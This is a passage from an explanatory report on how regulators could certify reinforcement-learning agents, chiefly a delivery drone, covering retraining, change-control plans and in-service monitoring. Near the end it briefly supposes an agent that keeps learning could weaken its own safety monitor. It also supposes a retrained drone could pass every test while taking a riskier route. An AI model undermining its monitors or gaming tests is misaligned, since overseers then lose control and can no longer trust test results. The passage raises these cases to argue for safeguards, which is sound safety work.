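Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code and operate computers. Product-safety laws such as those for aircraft or machines rarely apply to a general-purpose model by itself, but in the EU its developer has had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025. All such developers must provide documentation, with some exceptions for open models. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not the developer used reinforcement learning. A company that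 builds the model into a high-risk product may take on the product's duties too. EASA's Issue 03 would allow large language models in aviation only with strict limits on how critical their function is, according to mefby. In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to produce a safety case before a frontier training run continues, which would require approval much earlier than aviation does. An aviation authority can wait for the finished agent because a drone can't hurt anyone while it trains in a simulator. A language-model agent with access to real computers might do harm during training, so there is good reason to ask for a safety case earlier. The developer would have no final weights to test at that stage, so the safety case would have to show that the developer can contain the model and will notice new abilities before they become dangerous.

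### Whether an authority has certified an agent

There is no public record of an authority certifying a reinforcement-learning agent for a safety-critical function. The agents on the XQ-58A and X-62A flew in test programmes, with people or other software ready to take over. The teams running those programmes had permission to experiment, which is much narrower than approval of a product for routine use.

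Researchers have made more progress with supervised learning. The German Aerospace Center's paper cites work showing that some learned systems, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit conventional aviation processes up to level C. These results don't cover a system whose actions determine what it observes next.

The closest precedent is probably the original ACAS X, which takes its advice from a calculated table. Reinforcement learning solves a similar problem, but by trial and error instead of by calculating the answer from a complete model. The industry has published standards for ACAS X, so optimised behaviour can be acceptable. The important difference is that engineers can check the ACAS X table entry by entry.

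Such agents may be in use without a certificate. A US carmaker could include one in its driving software without asking an authority to approve it first, and a factory could use one for a robot with conventional safety functions. Militaries may also have approved some without making the approvals public.

### Evidence by regime

In the table, "required" means regulators expect the evidence under their rules or official guidance, and "accepted" means an applicant may use it to support a claim. "Not addressed" means the regime has no specific requirement, although an authority could still ask for the evidence. The EASA column describes the November 2025 draft, which is not in force and leaves out reinforcement learning, so the column shows what a similar rule for agents might require. The road column describes EU approval, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The medical column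 includes the FDA's nonbinding draft recommendations.

None of these regimes appears to explicitly require a reward function. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in the table without showing the authority how many points the agent lost for a crash.

| Evidence | EASA draft | EU road vehicles | EU machinery | US medical devices | US defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk or hazard analysis | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
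| Description of training data | Required | Not addressed | Not addressed | Required | Not addressed |
| Proof that a simulator is realistic | Not addressed for agents | Required if simulation supports approval | Not addressed | Accepted | Required if simulation supports a decision |
| Tests of the finished system | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Formal proof | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
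| Human override or automatic safe stop | Required | Required | Required, with exceptions | Accepted | Required for autonomous weapons |
| Monitoring or reporting in service | Required | Required | Required where the risk justifies it | Required | Required |

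## Retraining and changes after approval

Under any approval regime, the evidence for an agent applies to one set of weights. The developer will probably want to change those weights later, because operators meet new conditions or the monitor intervenes too often. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by editing a few lines and retesting whatever depends on them, but retraining can change any of the weights and so alter the agent's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault.

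### How retraining for wind can change flight in still air

Take an invented policy with only two weights, a and b:

turn = a × closeness + b × wind

Closeness to the tree and wind strength both run from 0 to 1. Their weights, a and b, start at 1 and 0, so at a closeness of 0.5 the drone turns with a strength of 0.5. The developer finds that it needs a strength of 1 at that closeness when the wind is 0.5, and retrains it on windy flights alone. Gradient descent, the usual way to adjust weights, changes each weight in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 0.5, so both weights rise by the same amount, 0.5, and the turn becomes 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.

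In still air the second term disappears, and the drone now turns with a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.5. None of the new training flights took place in still air. Raising b to 1 and leaving a alone would have fixed the problem without this side effect, but the two solutions behave the same in windy flights. Including calm flights in the retraining would reveal the difference.

A real policy network has thousands of weights, and many of them affect its response in most situations, so training it on a new task can erase earlier skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is common in agents that learn one Atari video game after another, unless the training method guards against it. Control agents can also get worse while practising a single task. This may have happened to Tetteh and Fleming's simulated four-legged robot, which scored high during training but did poorly in its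 final test.

A short retest can easily miss such a loss. If retraining left the delivery drone failing 5% of its calm flights, it would still have a 36% chance of completing 20 of them without a failure.

Flying the old and new policies through the same simulated forests and gusts helps reviewers compare them flight by flight. Suppose the old policy fails 20 of 1,000 flights and the new one fails 15. The new policy fails less often overall, but 12 of its failures might be on flights that the old one completed. A reviewer should look at those 12 first, because they show what the retraining broke.

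### Which old evidence survives a change

Ribeiro and colleagues rank changes by size. The largest are changes to the agent's inputs or actions, its learning algorithm or its training settings. Transfer learning, which brings in knowledge from another source, ranks second, followed by retraining and then extended training, which adds new situations without altering earlier behaviour. The table applies most of this ranking to the drone and adds one other change, a wider operating envelope.

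| Change | Example | What happens to the old evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New sensors or actions | Adding a camera | The policy needs new tests, and so does the simulated sensor |
| New algorithm | Replacing proximal policy optimisation | The policy needs new tests, but checks of the simulator still count |
| Retraining | More practice in wind | Tests of the code that executes the network still count; tests of the old weights don't |
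| Extended training | Adding snow | Old flight tests count only if the developer shows that behaviour elsewhere is unchanged |
| Wider operating envelope | Allowing 9 m/s of wind with the same weights | All old tests still count, but they don't cover the new conditions |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Widening the envelope doesn't change the software, yet the drone failed far more often at 9 m/s than at 4.5 m/s. Extended training ranks as the smallest change because earlier behaviour stays the same, but the developer can't know that until after the training.

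### The Delft update rules

Ribeiro and colleagues treat a retrained agent in a safety-critical role as a new model, because retraining can redefine how the weights relate inputs to actions. The rules they propose depend on their four levels, of which A is the most demanding:

- At level D, the applicant declares that the update won't hinder any existing function.
- At level C, the applicant runs extensive robustness tests over the expected range of operations.
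- At level B, retraining starts a new certification. The applicant can certify extended training separately, but only after demonstrating that it doesn't alter existing functions.
- At level A, any change to the model starts a new certification.

The exception at level B is hard to use with a single network, since nearly any retraining changes some commands slightly. An authority would have to decide how large a difference counts as an alteration. A developer could avoid this problem by freezing the old network and training a second one for the new situations. For example, the old network could fly the drone in winds up to 4.5 m/s and the new one in stronger wind. The approved weights would stay the same, and the developer would have to test the new network, the wind sensor and the moment of switching, which might come halfway through a turn.

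The level A rule is the easiest to defend on the evidence, but a developer who finds a rare fault might leave it in place to avoid a full certification. An authority could reduce this problem by letting the developer narrow the operating envelope or tighten the monitor straight away, while the retrained policy goes through certification.

### The American plan for medical devices

Since December 2022, US law has given makers of medical devices another option, which is to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to do this for devices that use AI, and FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025. The recommendations aren't binding, but a manufacturer that changes a device without following its approved plan generally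 breaks the law by selling it.

According to the 2024 text, a plan has three parts. The first describes a limited number of specific changes. The second is a protocol for how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It also sets the triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured shift in the data. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

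The manufacturer tests each update against both the original device and the most recent version. If it compared each update only with the one before and allowed a loss of one percentage point, ten updates could lower performance by ten points. An update compared only with the original could pass even if it erased every improvement made since. The tests also cover specifications that the update wasn't meant to change, to detect forgetting. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the update.

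Changes outside the plan will likely need a new submission. FDA gives a hypothetical example of software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies. The retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise that ability without a new submission.

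A listed change can fall outside the plan as well. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a reference standard that isn't the one in its protocol.

### A change plan for the drone

A drone developer can't use the medical route, but an aviation authority or an army could adopt the same idea. Retraining for wind would be a reasonable test. The planned change might extend the limit for single trees from 4.5 to 9 m/s, with the same sensors, actions and network.

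The retraining that Senczyszyn and colleagues describe would need some changes first. If the added stages covered all four windy conditions the team had tested, they took 12 million time steps, more than half the length of the original training. The team introduced the wind at increasing levels, so the agent may have trained last in 18 m/s wind, which is above the limit for flying the drone. A plan could require calm flights in every stage, and it would also have to list the new penalty for near misses.

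Next, the plan needs pass marks for the three old wind conditions as well as the new one. To show a success rate of at least 99% in each, the developer could run 299 episodes per condition and allow no failures. But an agent that truly fails once in 1,000 episodes would have only a 30% chance of passing all four tests. Running 628 episodes per condition and allowing two failures in each would show the same success rate and raise that chance to about 90%. This takes 2,512 episodes in total, which a simulator can run quickly.

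A bigger problem is that the original agent came within 0.25 m of a tree in still air, so a retrained agent that did the same would look no worse than the original. A change plan is based on the assumption that the first version deserved approval, so this drone would have to meet its separation requirement before anyone agreed on a plan for improving it.

The main doubt is whether a list of pass marks can define which changes to an agent are acceptable. None of the models in FDA's six examples treats a patient directly. The ventilator software recommends settings, and a health worker decides whether to use them. A retrained drone might learn to avoid gusts among the trees by flying above the forest. It would still pass every test of distance and success, but it could now meet crewed aircraft. The patient monitor's new ability needed approval only because the manufacturer wanted to advertise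 it, whereas the drone would fly its new route on its first flight after retraining.

A plan for an agent would therefore need limits on behaviour that the original agent never showed, such as a maximum altitude. The developer could also compare the old and new agents' altitudes, speeds and routes, and treat any large difference as a change outside the plan. With those additions, the approach could probably work for retraining within a fixed envelope if there is an independent monitor. It seems much weaker for new sensors or new kinds of terrain, where nobody yet knows which tests to agree on.

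### What to record in service

Crashes are too rare to give early warning. If the customer accepts one crash in a million deliveries and an update makes the drone ten times worse, the company can expect about 100,000 deliveries before the first crash. More frequent events reveal the problem sooner:

| Record | What it can show |
| --- | --- |
| Every monitor intervention, with the agent's command and the sensor readings | The agent is getting worse, or the monitor is too cautious |
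| The closest approach to an obstacle on each flight | Near misses that didn't trigger the monitor |
| Wind, visibility and terrain on every flight | Flights outside the operating envelope |
| The version of the weights | Which tests apply to the flight |

The company needs these records for uneventful flights too. Without them, it can't tell whether interventions doubled because the agent got worse or because the month was windier. FDA similarly asks manufacturers how they will track wrong diagnoses that aren't serious enough to count as adverse events.

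Thresholds have to allow for chance. Suppose the developer qualified the agent at a rate of ten interventions per 1,000 deliveries. A batch of 1,000 deliveries will have 19 or more interventions less than 1% of the time if the rate hasn't changed, and about 99% of the time if it has tripled. But a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day would still get a false alarm about once every two weeks, so that threshold is better for starting an investigation than for grounding the fleet.

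Flights should stop, without waiting for statistical evidence, if a drone is found to carry the wrong weights or if a collision occurs that the monitor should have prevented. Such a collision undermines the case for using an unproven agent, which depends on the monitor. Repeated flights outside the envelope call for tighter dispatch rules at first, since the agent may be working as well as before. Requalification makes sense if service records show that the simulator left out something important, because every simulated test then shares the same error.

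FDA also asks whether a manufacturer has criteria for going back to an earlier version. Restoring the old weights is quick, but the manufacturer must also restore the old operating limits. If a company replaced a wind-trained agent with its predecessor and kept flying in 9 m/s winds, the change could make things worse.

Published service records for learned controllers are scarce. Loon, a former Alphabet company, used a reinforcement-learning agent to keep high-altitude balloons near their stations, and in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific the agent outperformed the company's earlier controller. The experiment is evidence of performance outside a simulator, but a balloon's time on station is a poor measure of near misses. There is also no public count of the X-62A's automatic trips, so outsiders have no good baseline for how often a monitor should have to intervene.

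### Agents that keep learning in service

An agent that keeps learning in service can adapt to more than a worn propeller. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of air traffic, where aircraft, airlines and airports affect each other in ways that nobody can predict from any one of them. An agent could learn these effects by training in the real environment. But under their level A rule, each update would start a new certification, so the agent would have to learn them before approval.

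The main objection to letting agents keep learning after approval is that their new policies are untested. If 1,000 drones each learn from their own flights, the company soon has 1,000 different policies and no test results for any of them. The agents may also learn the wrong lesson from unusual events, or from someone who deliberately flies obstacles at them. Proposals that require frozen weights, including EASA's draft, avoid both problems.

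The FDA is more open to the idea. It will consider plans in which software installs updates automatically, including updates that differ between hospitals, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for these updates. It describes this as an evolving area and advises manufacturers to discuss such plans with it early.

One possible boundary for a drone is to freeze the main policy and let the agent learn only a small correction to its commands, limited to 0.5 m/s², for example. At 15 m/s, the worst correction would reduce braking from 10 to 9.5 m/s² and lengthen the stopping distance by about 0.6 m, which engineers could add to the monitor's margin. But small corrections can add up. A constant sideways error of 0.5 m/s² moves the drone 1 m off course in two seconds if nothing counteracts it.

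The developer would also have to limit how often the correction changes and how much the agent may experiment near obstacles or people. The monitor must stay outside the learning process, or the agent could weaken the one part that the developer has shown to work.

A more cautious approach is to collect experience from the whole fleet, retrain one policy on the ground and test it before release. Drones would adapt within days instead of seconds, and all of them would fly the same tested weights. Frequent updates are still risky because no test catches every bad policy. If the company retrained daily, one update in ten was bad, and each bad update had a 5% chance of passing, about two bad updates would reach the fleet each year.
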